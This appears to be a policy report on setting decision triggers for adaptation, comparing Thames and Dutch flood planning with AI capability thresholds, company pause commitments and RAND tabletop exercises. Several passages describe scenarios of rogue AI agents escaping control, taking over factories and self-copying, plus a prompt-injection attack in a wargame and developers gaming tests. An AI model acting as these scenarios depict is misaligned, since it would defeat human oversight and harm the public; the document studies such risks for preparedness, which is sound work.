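The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes the ten signposts the agency tracks. One is how often the barrier closes. Frequent closures obstruct ships and leave less time for maintenance, so the agency will raise the upstream walls to keep the average below 50 a year. In the year to mid-2014 the barrier closed 50 times, but only two other years had more than ten closures, and by 2020 there was still no statistically significant upward trend. That one unusual year would have set off a trigger based on a single year's count. Sea level is a steadier signpost. At Southend it rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018,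 and by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018.

According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials check the signposts every five years and update the plan every ten. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists several dates that changed in the first full update, published in 2023. The deadline for raising upstream walls moved from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's successor from 2050 to 2040. The agency also reopened the choice of successor because the two options it originally favoured no longer had a clear economic advantage.

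The agency had adopted a higher projection of future sea levels and a higher estimate of normal high tides. Both meant that the upstream walls would need work sooner, although the sea had not been rising faster than the original plan assumed. The agency also brought the decision on the barrier's successor forward by ten years, but for a different reason. The successor still has to be working by 2070, but the agency now takes a more realistic view of how slowly institutions work and allows 30 years for planning, approval and construction instead of 20.

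The agency bases its dates on the highest official projection, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, and tests the plan against other projections. This is neither stalling nor middle-case planning. But after 14 years the agency has not faced its most expensive decision. The plan is therefore stronger evidence that officials can keep triggers up to date than that they will pay when a trigger is reached. The agency maintains only 12 percent of the estuary's fixed defences. An 1879 law lets it repair neglected walls in London and charge the owners, but the agency has no express power to force owners elsewhere to repair theirs.

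### The Dutch Delta Programme

For part of their planning, researchers in the Netherlands studied fixed amounts of sea-level rise, from half a metre to five metres, and used climate scenarios only to estimate when each might occur. They chose this approach in 2019 because scenarios change regularly, according to Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (2026), a letter from the infrastructure minister to parliament. When climate researchers dropped their highest emissions scenarios in 2026, the Dutch findings about each water level still held, although some levels may now arrive later.

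The letter links specific amounts of sea level rise to specific problems. At 0.4 metres, the port of IJmuiden starts to need pumps to replace the natural flow of river water out to sea. From 0.6 metres, the existing storm surge barriers will close more often. At one metre, 60 percent of the main flood defences, more than 2,100 kilometres, will have to be higher and wider than in 2050.

A flood defence's age can be a more important signpost than sea level. The minister expects to replace the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam between 2070 and 2100 because it will have reached the end of its life. The sea may be about 70 cm higher by then. The Delta Programme puts the earliest replacement date at about 2065, under the worst conditions, including the fastest sea-level rise.

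The Delta Programme's *Signal Group* explains that a group of experts advises the government's delta commissioner every year on whether new developments justify changing course. A full review follows every six years. The second, published in September 2026, concluded that the existing course could not continue, according to Deltaprogramma (2025), the programme's regularly updated page on the reviews. The review called for immediate preparations to replace the Maeslant barrier, almost 40 years before the earliest replacement date. It also called for about €2 billion of work at IJmuiden and at least a doubling of water spending, from 1 to 2 percent of national income, as DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reported. The review changed the official advice, but the government still has to find the money.

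Projects tend to run late even after they have been agreed. *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026), a report by the Dutch national auditor, the Algemene Rekenkamer, found delays in nearly three quarters of the freshwater measures it examined from 2015 to 2021. Planners who base triggers on official construction times will probably set them too late.

### When to set a trigger

A trigger must leave enough time to detect the change, decide what to do and build the response before the danger level is reached. Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, set out the calculation for the Thames. Planners identify the level at which they need a new defence, estimate how long it would take to plan and build, and project the signpost forward from its measured rate of change. They then count back that lead time from the date when the signpost is projected to reach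 that level. Because the projection is uncertain, they draw a band around it and use the earlier decision date.

For a signpost that rises at a steady rate:

Trigger level = danger level − (annual rise × lead time in years)

With a lead time of 30 years and a rise of 3.6 mm a year, the trigger should be 11 cm below the danger level. But the agency's highest projection implies an average of about 10.5 mm a year, which would put the trigger 31 cm below. If planners assumed the slower rate and the sea rose at the faster one, they would have only ten years to complete a 30-year project.

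For a signpost that keeps doubling, the formula is:

Trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a government wants new controls in force before AI systems can complete software tasks of 640 hours, or 16 working weeks, and the length of task they can complete doubles every four months. A law takes two years, or six doublings, so legislators have to start when AI can complete tasks of 640 ÷ 64 = 10 hours. If it also takes four months to obtain reliable measurements and eight months to hire and equip inspectors, the lead time is three years, or nine doublings, and the trigger falls to 75-minute tasks.

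| Steps left after the trigger | Lead time | Doublings | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure, pass a law, build an agency | 36 months | 9 | 1.25 hours |
| Pass a law | 24 months | 6 | 10 hours |
| Measure, then use an existing law and agency | 8 months | 2 | 160 hours |

The danger level is hypothetical, but the example shows how early a slow institution would have to act. Few legislators would rewrite the law because an AI model could do 75 minutes of programming. Leading models would already have passed the first two triggers by February 2026, when they reached 12 hours.

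The last row is the most practical. A government can pass a law in advance that gives an agency certain powers only when AI reaches a specified level, and can hire the agency's core staff before then. This is like securing land for a barrier that London may never build. Both require some spending now, but they let officials postpone the more disruptive action until the evidence is stronger.

A shorter lead time also leaves less room for measurement error. The 12-hour measurement had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so with a four-month doubling time, the true level could have been anywhere from about five months behind the estimate to about ten months ahead of it. A ten-month error would use up less than a third of a three-year lead time, but it would exceed an eight-month one.

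Misjudging the rate of progress can be just as serious. If legislators assumed a doubling time of seven months, as the OECD did, they would start the two-year law at 59 hours. If the real doubling time was four months, AI would reach the danger level about 14 months later, and the law would be ten months late.

Both formulas assume fairly smooth change, but capabilities can jump. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) cites OpenAI's o3 model, which solved more than 25 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics benchmark when previous models had solved 2 percent. A trigger set at 10 percent would have given no warning before the score passed 20 percent. Governments therefore need frequent measurements, preferably during training, and need to make some preparations without waiting for a trigger.

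### AI thresholds in company policies and law

Several AI developers have published if-then commitments, promising specific safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has High and Critical levels, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. As Mengesha describes, these policies have included promises to withhold a model or halt work if the safeguards aren't ready, and they name the people who decide.

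Legislators have mostly set thresholds by the amount of computing used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

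| Threshold | What counts | Who measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety levels | Dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards and, until February 2026, a promise to pause if they weren't ready |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | OpenAI | At High, safeguards before release. At Critical, safeguards during development too |
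| EU AI Act | Training computation above 10^25 operations | The developer, which notifies the European Commission | Testing, risk reduction, security and reports of serious incidents |
| California's act | Training computation above 10^26 operations, plus revenue for the strictest duties | The developer | Published safety information and reports of critical incidents, normally within 15 days |

In every row, the developer takes the first measurement. On the Thames, a public agency reads the tide gauges, and no product launch depends on the result. Outside evaluators can check a company's tests, but they usually need the company to grant them access.

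Computation is useful as an early signpost because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. The EU requires developers to give notice within two weeks of meeting its threshold or learning that they will meet it. This can warn officials before the model exists, whereas a capability test cannot be run until there is a model.

Training computation is a poor measure of danger, however. Kolt and colleagues report that the computation used for training grew four- to five-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, training runs grow from the European threshold to the Californian one in about 18 months, so a fixed threshold soon covers many more models. Developers can also make a model more capable by giving it more computing power to reason with after training, which doesn't count towards either threshold. A law based only on training computation could therefore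 cover a relatively harmless large model and miss a dangerous smaller one.

Crossing either legal threshold leads mainly to testing and reporting, and doesn't in itself oblige a developer to stop, so false alarms do fairly little harm. But reports are only the first part of a trigger, because an official still has to decide what to do with them.

The laws are also vague about how their rules should change. Kolt and colleagues note that the AI Act lets the EU revise its list of high-risk uses but doesn't make clear what information would lead it to do so. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, since detailed rules can't anticipate every situation. One compromise, suggested by the Thames plan, is to fix the date of a review and the signposts it must examine but leave its conclusion open.

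### Company commitments under pressure in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its original policy, from 2023, had promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Nine months later, organisers of a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the decision in their criticism, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

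A serious argument for dropping such a promise is that if one company pauses while its competitors continue, a less careful developer may produce the same dangerous capability a few months later. But that was equally true in 2023, when the promise was easy to keep because the models were far from the higher thresholds. If a company withdraws a commitment as keeping it gets harder, governments can't rely on it much when they plan.

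In August 2026, OpenAI stated that it could not rule out critical cyber capability. Its 2025 framework had called for halting further development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but it is unclear whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching that level. If the trigger requires proof of the capability, a developer can continue for as long as its tests are inconclusive. A rule that treats doubt as enough is safer and gives companies a reason to improve their tests, but it will cause more false alarms, and a developer may have to stop because its tests are poor.

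On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). This was much narrower than a halt to development.

A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also introduced a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

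These changes shorten the last part of the lead time to almost nothing. The company still has to notice a problem and decide to give the order, and each step could take much longer than 35 seconds.

The two pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes stop valuable work on its own, which sceptics of voluntary commitments might not have expected. But both were short, and OpenAI decided when to resume. They are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for six months while a competitor caught up, the situation Anthropic's abandoned promise was meant to cover.

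### The coordination gap

In a paper published in March 2026, Mengesha identifies a problem that would remain even if every company kept its promises. Developers publish the capability levels that concern them, but cloud providers, hospitals, regulators and rival developers don't know what the others would do when a model reaches one. In a crisis, they would have to discuss this for the first time or act without knowing how the others would respond.

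Suppose a developer finds that its model can break into well-defended computer networks and follows its policy by cutting off public access. Electricity companies that use the model to find weaknesses in their own computer networks immediately lose that protection. A competitor keeps selling an equally capable model, so attackers switch to it and the electricity companies are worse off. If the companies and the regulator had known about the plan, the companies could have arranged to keep their access, and the regulator could have approached the competitor first.

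Mengesha supports the argument with experiments on climate cooperation. Participants decide how much to contribute to preventing a catastrophe, which happens if the group's total contributions fall below a threshold. When they don't know where the threshold is, contributions collapse, even among people who would prefer to cooperate, because each expects the others to give too little and sees no point in giving more. AI developers and governments disagree about which capabilities are dangerous, so the same could happen among developers.

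The proposed remedy is a public registry. An independent panel would write crisis scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating the threshold at which they would act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts, and exercises would test the plans. Sensitive filings would stay restricted. Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and a company that failed to act at its declared trigger could forfeit a bond.

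International health rules already work partly this way, by requiring countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The nuclear industry has a shared scale for classifying accidents, so people don't have to argue about terms during one. AI incidents are harder to classify. For example, it isn't obvious which agency should lead if a model copies itself outside its developer's control but does nothing harmful.

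The registry would probably work best where the parties want the same result and only lack information, as with the electricity companies, and would help less where they compete. Two developers who each file a plan to pause if the other does have started to form an agreement, but if each plans to continue if the other does, they learn only that neither will stop. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has already proposed letting developers lower their safeguards when another developer passes a threshold without those safeguards. A bond might not change this, because a company that stood to lose £1 billion by pausing would rather forfeit £50 million.

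Nobody has tested the registry, and Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans they have no ability or intention to carry out. Still, a small version would need only a few scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, so people could try it before settling how to enforce it.

### Errors, gaming and renegotiation

Mengesha notes that false alarms erode a trigger system's credibility and lead to pressure for weaker standards, while missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed. Planners can't eliminate both, but they can set higher triggers for actions that would be more disruptive if the alarm were false. A low trigger suits extra testing or a call to the regulator, because a false alarm would disrupt little. A high trigger, confirmed by a second measurement, makes more sense for shutting down a service that hospitals use.

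Gaming is a bigger problem for AI than for flood planning. A developer can choose easier tests, delay them until after a launch, or keep training computation just below a legal limit. Using several signposts makes this harder, especially if an outside body runs some of the tests and the developer doesn't know which ones. Incidents and actual use should also be signposts, since a developer can't prepare for them as it can for a test.

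Renegotiation can be a sign that a plan is working. The Environment Agency moved two major deadlines, and Thames planners lowered the limit on barrier closures from 70 a year, the figure Ramsbottom and Reeder used, to 50. Planners who answer to the public made those changes, and the review of the deadlines was scheduled and its evidence published. Anthropic, by contrast, changed a promise that restricted its own business. A developer could reduce the suspicion this causes by announcing in advance when it will review its thresholds, asking an outside body to assess any change that weakens them, and keeping the old rule in force until that assessment is public.

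Even an unreliable trigger is usually better than none, because without one nobody can show that a company or ministry has waited too long. Anthropic's reversal attracted criticism because people could compare it with a written promise. Governments should treat such promises as useful evidence of a company's intentions, but plan for the possibility that the company may withdraw them when they become burdensome.

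## Tabletop exercises on rapid AI progress

When a trigger is met, officials may have to make a kind of decision they have never made before. A tabletop exercise lets them practice that decision in an invented crisis and see what they would be missing. RAND has built a series of these exercises around artificial general intelligence (AGI), under the names "Day After AGI" and Infinite Potential. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 sessions using nine scenarios by autumn 2025. The total has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's overview of the series, *"Day After" AGI Games*.

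Each session lasts two hours. In the standard version, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the department heads who advise the president on security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. They ask questions, argue over options that their imaginary staff have prepared, and settle on advice for the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players must advise the president again and reconsider their first recommendations. Some groups also work backwards to identify what could have prevented the crisis.

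RAND intends every crisis in its exercises to be a signpost, an event suggesting that a particular AI future has begun. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025; several reports in the series share this title) argues that the US government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly through policies made in advance, because its effects could be huge but nobody can specify them. Policy will more probably develop incident by incident, so the researchers want to know what officials would need when an incident comes. Notetakers record the judgements the players' advice depended on, the capabilities they wished the government had, and the "playbooks", or written response plans, they wanted ready.

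### What the players faced

In the Two Moonshots exercise, which RAND ran six times, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players often recommended investing capital and loosening energy rules. Players also looked for sensitive or even classified data that the government could open to AI companies.

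Players disagreed about China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Anyone who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to move faster than normal government procedure allows.

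All of this depended on whether the claims about AGI were true, and players wanted the government to be able to check them. A company's announcement is a poor signpost, because the company gains from making it. How long players thought they had to respond also varied with what they thought "AGI" meant. A government that wanted to use AGI as a trigger would need to agree on a test for it beforehand.

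Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world and started taking over factories.

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In every session, players first argued about who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against a country while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess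 could rule out the right response.

Players therefore looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They called these options "no-regret", meaning that they would make sense for any suspect, which is a narrower test than making sense across AI futures. Isolating a data centre that turns out not to be compromised could also cut off a hospital or a bank.

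All four groups wanted to shut down the infected machines without shutting down everything else, but they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown with the companies that own them. Lacking anything better, they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players in one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks needed to organise any of this.

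Two groups discussed what the public should do, but neither reached agreement. Some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

Fifty people took part in the four sessions, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the third session, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts and only one came from government, while all 11 players in the fourth came from government. These different groups asked for many of the same things, which is mildly reassuring. RAND's breakdown has no category for people from AI companies or infrastructure operators, although the players concluded that they could do little without such companies. People from those companies might have been able to tell the players whether they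 could isolate the agents, and how quickly.

Participation is best documented for the Viral Uplift scenario, which had 119 participants across ten sessions. In it, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players debated whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only made existing methods more effective, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is closer to a no-regret measure than anything the players wanted in Robot Insurgency, because it would help against a natural pandemic even if AI progress stalled.

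RAND has also run a scenario called Cyber Surprise, and it held 26 economic games between April 2025 and May 2026 with players from government, business and civil society. Sytsma and three RAND colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential* that players in nearly every economic game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly. They conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government has.

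A short crisis game is not well suited to that question. Its designers have to decide how many people lose their jobs and how fast, so the players can't discover that, though they can discover who would have to act and with what authority. A simple calculation, like the earlier one for an unemployment fund, is more useful for estimating when the safety net would fail.

### European cabinets and a national champion

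RAND Europe adapted the format with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each of three sessions, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the results.

The crisis involved FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had funded and promoted. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. At first the government could pressure the developer, though that meant admitting its own failure and damaging a company it had presented as a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressuring the first developer would no longer solve the problem.

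The officials spent time arguing over whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem when they could have been responding. This is some of the most useful evidence from any of the exercises because it shows what the players did, not just their opinions. Afterwards, they wanted thresholds agreed in advance. They also had only the developer's assessment of how dangerous the model was. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use funding and public contracts to get better information from developers, which is easiest to do before the money has been paid.

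### What recurs, and what depends on the crisis

| Exercise | Judgement the players had to make | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Whether the claims about AGI were true | A way to check them, and a framework for working with AI companies |
| Robot Insurgency | Who had launched the attack | Fast analysis of AI agents, and targeted shutdowns with companies' help |
| Viral Uplift | How much AI had changed the biological threat | Early warning of outbreaks, and monitoring of who could make such weapons |
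| European sessions | Whether the attacks were a national crisis | Independent testing of models, and agreed thresholds |

Players in all these exercises wanted to know more about what AI systems could do or who was using them. In three of the four, they also wanted a better way to work with the developers or other companies involved. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), another RAND report, similarly recommends more AI expertise in government and more resilient infrastructure. Institutional and international coordination also ranked near the top in the pilot that scored crisis powers, which didn't use a game.

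The right policy towards China, by contrast, depended almost entirely on the scenario. Players facing a rogue AI wanted a back channel to Beijing, while those facing a Chinese AGI programme were divided between competing and cooperating. A government that ran only one of these games could become confident in a China policy that it would have doubted after running the other. Disease surveillance and looser energy rules were also responses to particular crises.

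Players may keep asking for better information and a plan partly because of the exercise format. Anyone given two hours, an incomplete briefing and a disaster to manage would probably do the same. RAND could check this by giving some groups a familiar emergency, such as a hurricane. If those players asked for information and playbooks just as often, the repeated requests would be weak evidence about AI in particular. The more specific requests, for independent model testing or a way to switch off delivery robots, would still be informative.

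### Intelligence Rising, 2020 to 2024

Intelligence Rising, an older game, covers a longer stretch of time. Teams represent governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, competing to build AI that would radically transform the world. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent specialist gathered these lessons by putting structured questions to the three lead facilitators, so they depend on what the facilitators remembered and found striking.

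Companies in the game usually raced each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it lower priority internally. Governments reacted slowly. Teams frequently stole each other's trained models or technical secrets. Often, the teams split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and several then reached transformative AI at about the same time. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying it. Good endings almost always required cooperation between competitors, which usually happened only when governments imposed it.

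Some later events fit this picture. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promises to pause in February 2026, and *Red Kraken*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a speech in which Xi Jinping cast Beijing as leader of a new global AI order. OpenAI's two voluntary pauses in 2026 fit less well, and nothing like the game's military attack on a rival's AI has happened so far. The game produced a dozen recurring storylines, so it was likely to get several right, and a few matches don't show that it is a good predictor.

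The facilitators say that running the game made them much more worried that an AI race could lead to war. This change deserves some suspicion because the game puts players in a race from the start, so it can't provide evidence that a race is likely. But it can show how people behave once they are in one, and watching 43 groups struggle to cooperate is a reasonable basis for concern about that behavior.

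Facilitators, who had watched many possible paths play out, also learned that informed people disagree widely about how AI progress will unfold, and they concluded that policies should work across many of those paths. They still found the implications of continued rapid progress hard to accept. Despite years of modelling fast progress, they were emotionally unprepared when a much more capable system was released as a product with little warning, although they were able to adapt their work afterwards. Exercises may help people recover faster from such a shock, even if they don't prevent it.

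### Governments at the table

Governments took part in several exercises in 2025 and 2026. Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted the Ottawa workshop that Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe, and Britain's AI Security Institute helped develop the European sessions. On 21 July 2026, CSIS led an exercise with members of two committees of the US House of Representatives, one on homeland security and the other on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

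The lawmakers played the American government in a crisis set in summer 2027. An AI agent called Red Kraken played the Chinese government. CSIS had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Defense One (2026), reporting on what appears to be the same exercise, describes attacks that used stolen credentials and interfered with logistics. The last attack was a prompt injection, which tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions.

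An AI opponent has a clear advantage for research because it can play many sessions without tiring, so differences between groups are more likely to come from the groups themselves. However, the 150 operations had all been detected and documented, so the agent may have learned less about China's most successful methods than about those that were discovered.

A research organisation ran or co-hosted each of these exercises, perhaps partly because think tanks publish their results, while ministries that test their own crisis plans have good reasons to keep the weaknesses secret. Even at the congressional exercise, reporters had to leave the room so that lawmakers and staff could speak more freely. This privacy makes an exercise more useful to participants, but it leaves less evidence for the public.

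In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that the industry is also planning for the worst case. If governments and companies rehearse separately, they could still surprise each other in a real crisis. Mengesha's proposed registry is meant to close this coordination gap.

Laws, plans and appointments are difficult to trace to any of these exercises. RAND's reports on them record what players wanted, and an official who later hires model testers might be acting on the exercise, on a real incident, or on advice that predated both. A government could make the connection clearer by announcing, six months after an exercise, which gaps it had closed and who was responsible for the rest. Without such follow-up, a department can repeat the exercise every year and find the same gaps.

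### How far to trust the results

The designers of a tabletop exercise influence its findings through the scenario they write. Smith and colleagues report that attribution emerged as a key need in Robot Insurgency, but their scenario hid the attacker's identity and asked players to consider who it was. In the European sessions, officials found it awkward to act against a national champion that the designers had included in the scenario. The same situations could arise in reality, so the findings show what matters if such a crisis happens, but they do not show that governments should prepare for it before other crises.

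Smith and colleagues chose to emphasise loss of control because the danger could be very large, although they acknowledge that it is unclear how it would happen. RAND paid for the work from its own income and from gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, both prominent funders of work on catastrophic AI risk. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. A department that remains sceptical about the choice of crisis could write its own scenario.

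RAND's main reply is that the aim is, in Girven's words, "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues add that games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they are related. This is a good defence of using games to find questions, but not of using them to rank spending, because preparedness costs money and a government still has to decide which crises to prepare for.

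Players also know that their decisions won't be carried out, so they may recommend drastic measures, such as an electromagnetic pulse weapon, more readily than they would if they had to answer to voters for the resulting blackout. They may also hesitate over a difficult choice that a real emergency would force them to make. RAND partly compensates by recruiting people who have held senior posts, and two of the Robot Insurgency groups included current or former principals playing roles they knew from experience.

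Real ministers have staff, though, while the players had only two hours and an expert to question. When a group doesn't know whether the government can order a cloud provider to cut off a customer, the government may lack that power or the players may not know it exists. Lawyers can settle that in a few days by checking the statutes. Every gap found in an exercise should get a similar check before anyone asks for money to fill it.

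Repeating a game adds less evidence than you would expect from the number of players. People in the same session hear the same briefing and influence each other, so the 119 participants in Viral Uplift amount to something closer to ten observations. If RAND had drawn its groups at random, all four Robot Insurgency groups would share a view about 5 percent of the time even if only 47 percent of all possible groups held it (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). For ten out of ten groups to share a view that often, 74 percent of all possible groups would have to hold it.

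RAND invited people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, and then others whom those people recommended, so its groups were not a random sample. It also made small changes to the scenario and the options between sessions to sharpen the discussion. Both choices were sensible because Smith and colleagues wanted to collect ideas from varied people, but they make "all groups agreed" a weaker statement than it sounds.

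### When a vivid story starts to look likely

An official who has spent two hours fighting rogue AI agents in an exercise may leave with an inflated idea of how likely they are. *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI, shows how hard it is to prevent this misreading. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) drew on wargames, among other sources, and aimed for predictive accuracy. Seven months after publication, they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI but that their median estimates were somewhat later. Readers who remember the title will remember 2027, even though a year can be the most likely one with a probability of only 15 percent.

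People who run scenario workshops reply that scenarios are meant to be concrete. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive*, written for a July 2026 workshop in Washington, presents scenarios as a shared, concrete future to discuss instead of debating probabilities in the abstract. That is a fair point, because a group that has to agree on the odds first may never get to the decision. The workshop also used two scenarios, one slow and one fast, which makes it harder to leave with a single future in mind.

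RAND's games usually give each group one crisis. In the transport experiments, experts who worked with a single scenario tended to shift their judgements to fit it, and the same could happen to players in these games. A ministry could correct for this by adding a third turn. After the players have paid for an emergency AI unit, the facilitator moves the date forward three years and tells them that progress has slowed, the unit has had nothing to do, and the finance minister wants the money back. The players would then have to say which parts they would keep, which would directly test whether their measures are robust.

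The designers' most promising reply to their critics is to change the games. Smith and colleagues plan some versions that give players some of what earlier groups asked for, such as a way to attribute attacks quickly, and others in which players criticise a ready-made playbook. If quick attribution did not change players' decisions, the government might spend the money for it on something else.

To learn this reliably, RAND would need to randomly choose which groups get the new capability and measure the same outcome in all of them. Suppose 40 percent of groups without it agreed on a response by the end of the first turn, compared with 80 percent of groups with it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, RAND would need about 23 groups of each kind, or 46 sessions with roughly 550 players. That is a lot of people for one question, but RAND has already run hundreds of sessions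 and could manage it.

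## United States strategies for an unknown pace of progress

RAND's games help officials find out what they would lack in a crisis, but the United States also has to decide what to do before one comes. American analysts who agree that nobody knows how fast AI will advance recommend four different strategies. Some would invest in keeping many options open, some would prepare for the most dangerous case, and others would commit to bringing about one particular future. A fourth group expects AI to spread slowly and would rely on resilience, the ability to absorb accidents and recover from them.

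### Keeping options open

RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises, starts from seven strategies the country might eventually need. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

| Strategy | What the United States would do | When it makes most sense |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead development and suppress rivals | One country can gain and keep a decisive lead |
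| Co-Development | Build safe superintelligence with a group that includes China | People can coexist with advanced AI, and countries can check each other's restraint |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally and get better at recovering from accidents | Coexistence is possible without a binding agreement |
| Moratorium | Seek a verified global halt above set thresholds | Danger is close, and countries can restrain themselves together |
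| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and stop foreign programmes, by force if necessary | Danger is close, and suppression works |
| Continuity of Society | Build protected, self-sufficient settlements | Everything else has failed |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets and competition to make AI safe | Holding AI back is more dangerous than building it |

Since nobody knows which of these conditions will hold, RAND recommends that the government fund four kinds of preparation now. Safety research, along with tools that keep people in control of AI, would improve the odds that coexistence is possible. A moratorium would require a security architecture that lets the government see what AI developers are doing at home and abroad and check whether other countries are keeping an agreement. Modernised defence and intelligence agencies would matter most for Dominance and Deterrence. Emergency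 plans and wider knowledge of AI would help citizens, firms and officials respond under almost any strategy.

Predd, Baker and colleagues had already described the ecosystem for coexistence and the security architecture in March 2026, in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They presented both as prerequisites for benefiting from AI at all, and hoped that people with opposed strategies could build them together.

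Pursuing some options closes off others. If American companies keep adding computing power to preserve a lead, breaking a later moratorium becomes more dangerous, because everyone would resume the race with far more chips. If the government slows those companies to protect the chance of a moratorium, it may lose the lead that Dominance requires. Policymakers still have to judge which futures are likely in order to decide which options to give up.

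Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a narrower strategy in which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. It would neither try to win the race to AGI nor restrict its pace. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when a country whose missiles could survive a first strike had less reason to fire first. Likewise, a country that could withstand a rival reaching AGI first would have less reason to race. The plan works only if no country can gain a decisive lead, since a rival with such a lead could defeat the defences too.

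*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, an earlier RAND study (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025), compared six archetypal strategies and ended with several no-regret steps as foundations for a national strategy.

### What an option is worth

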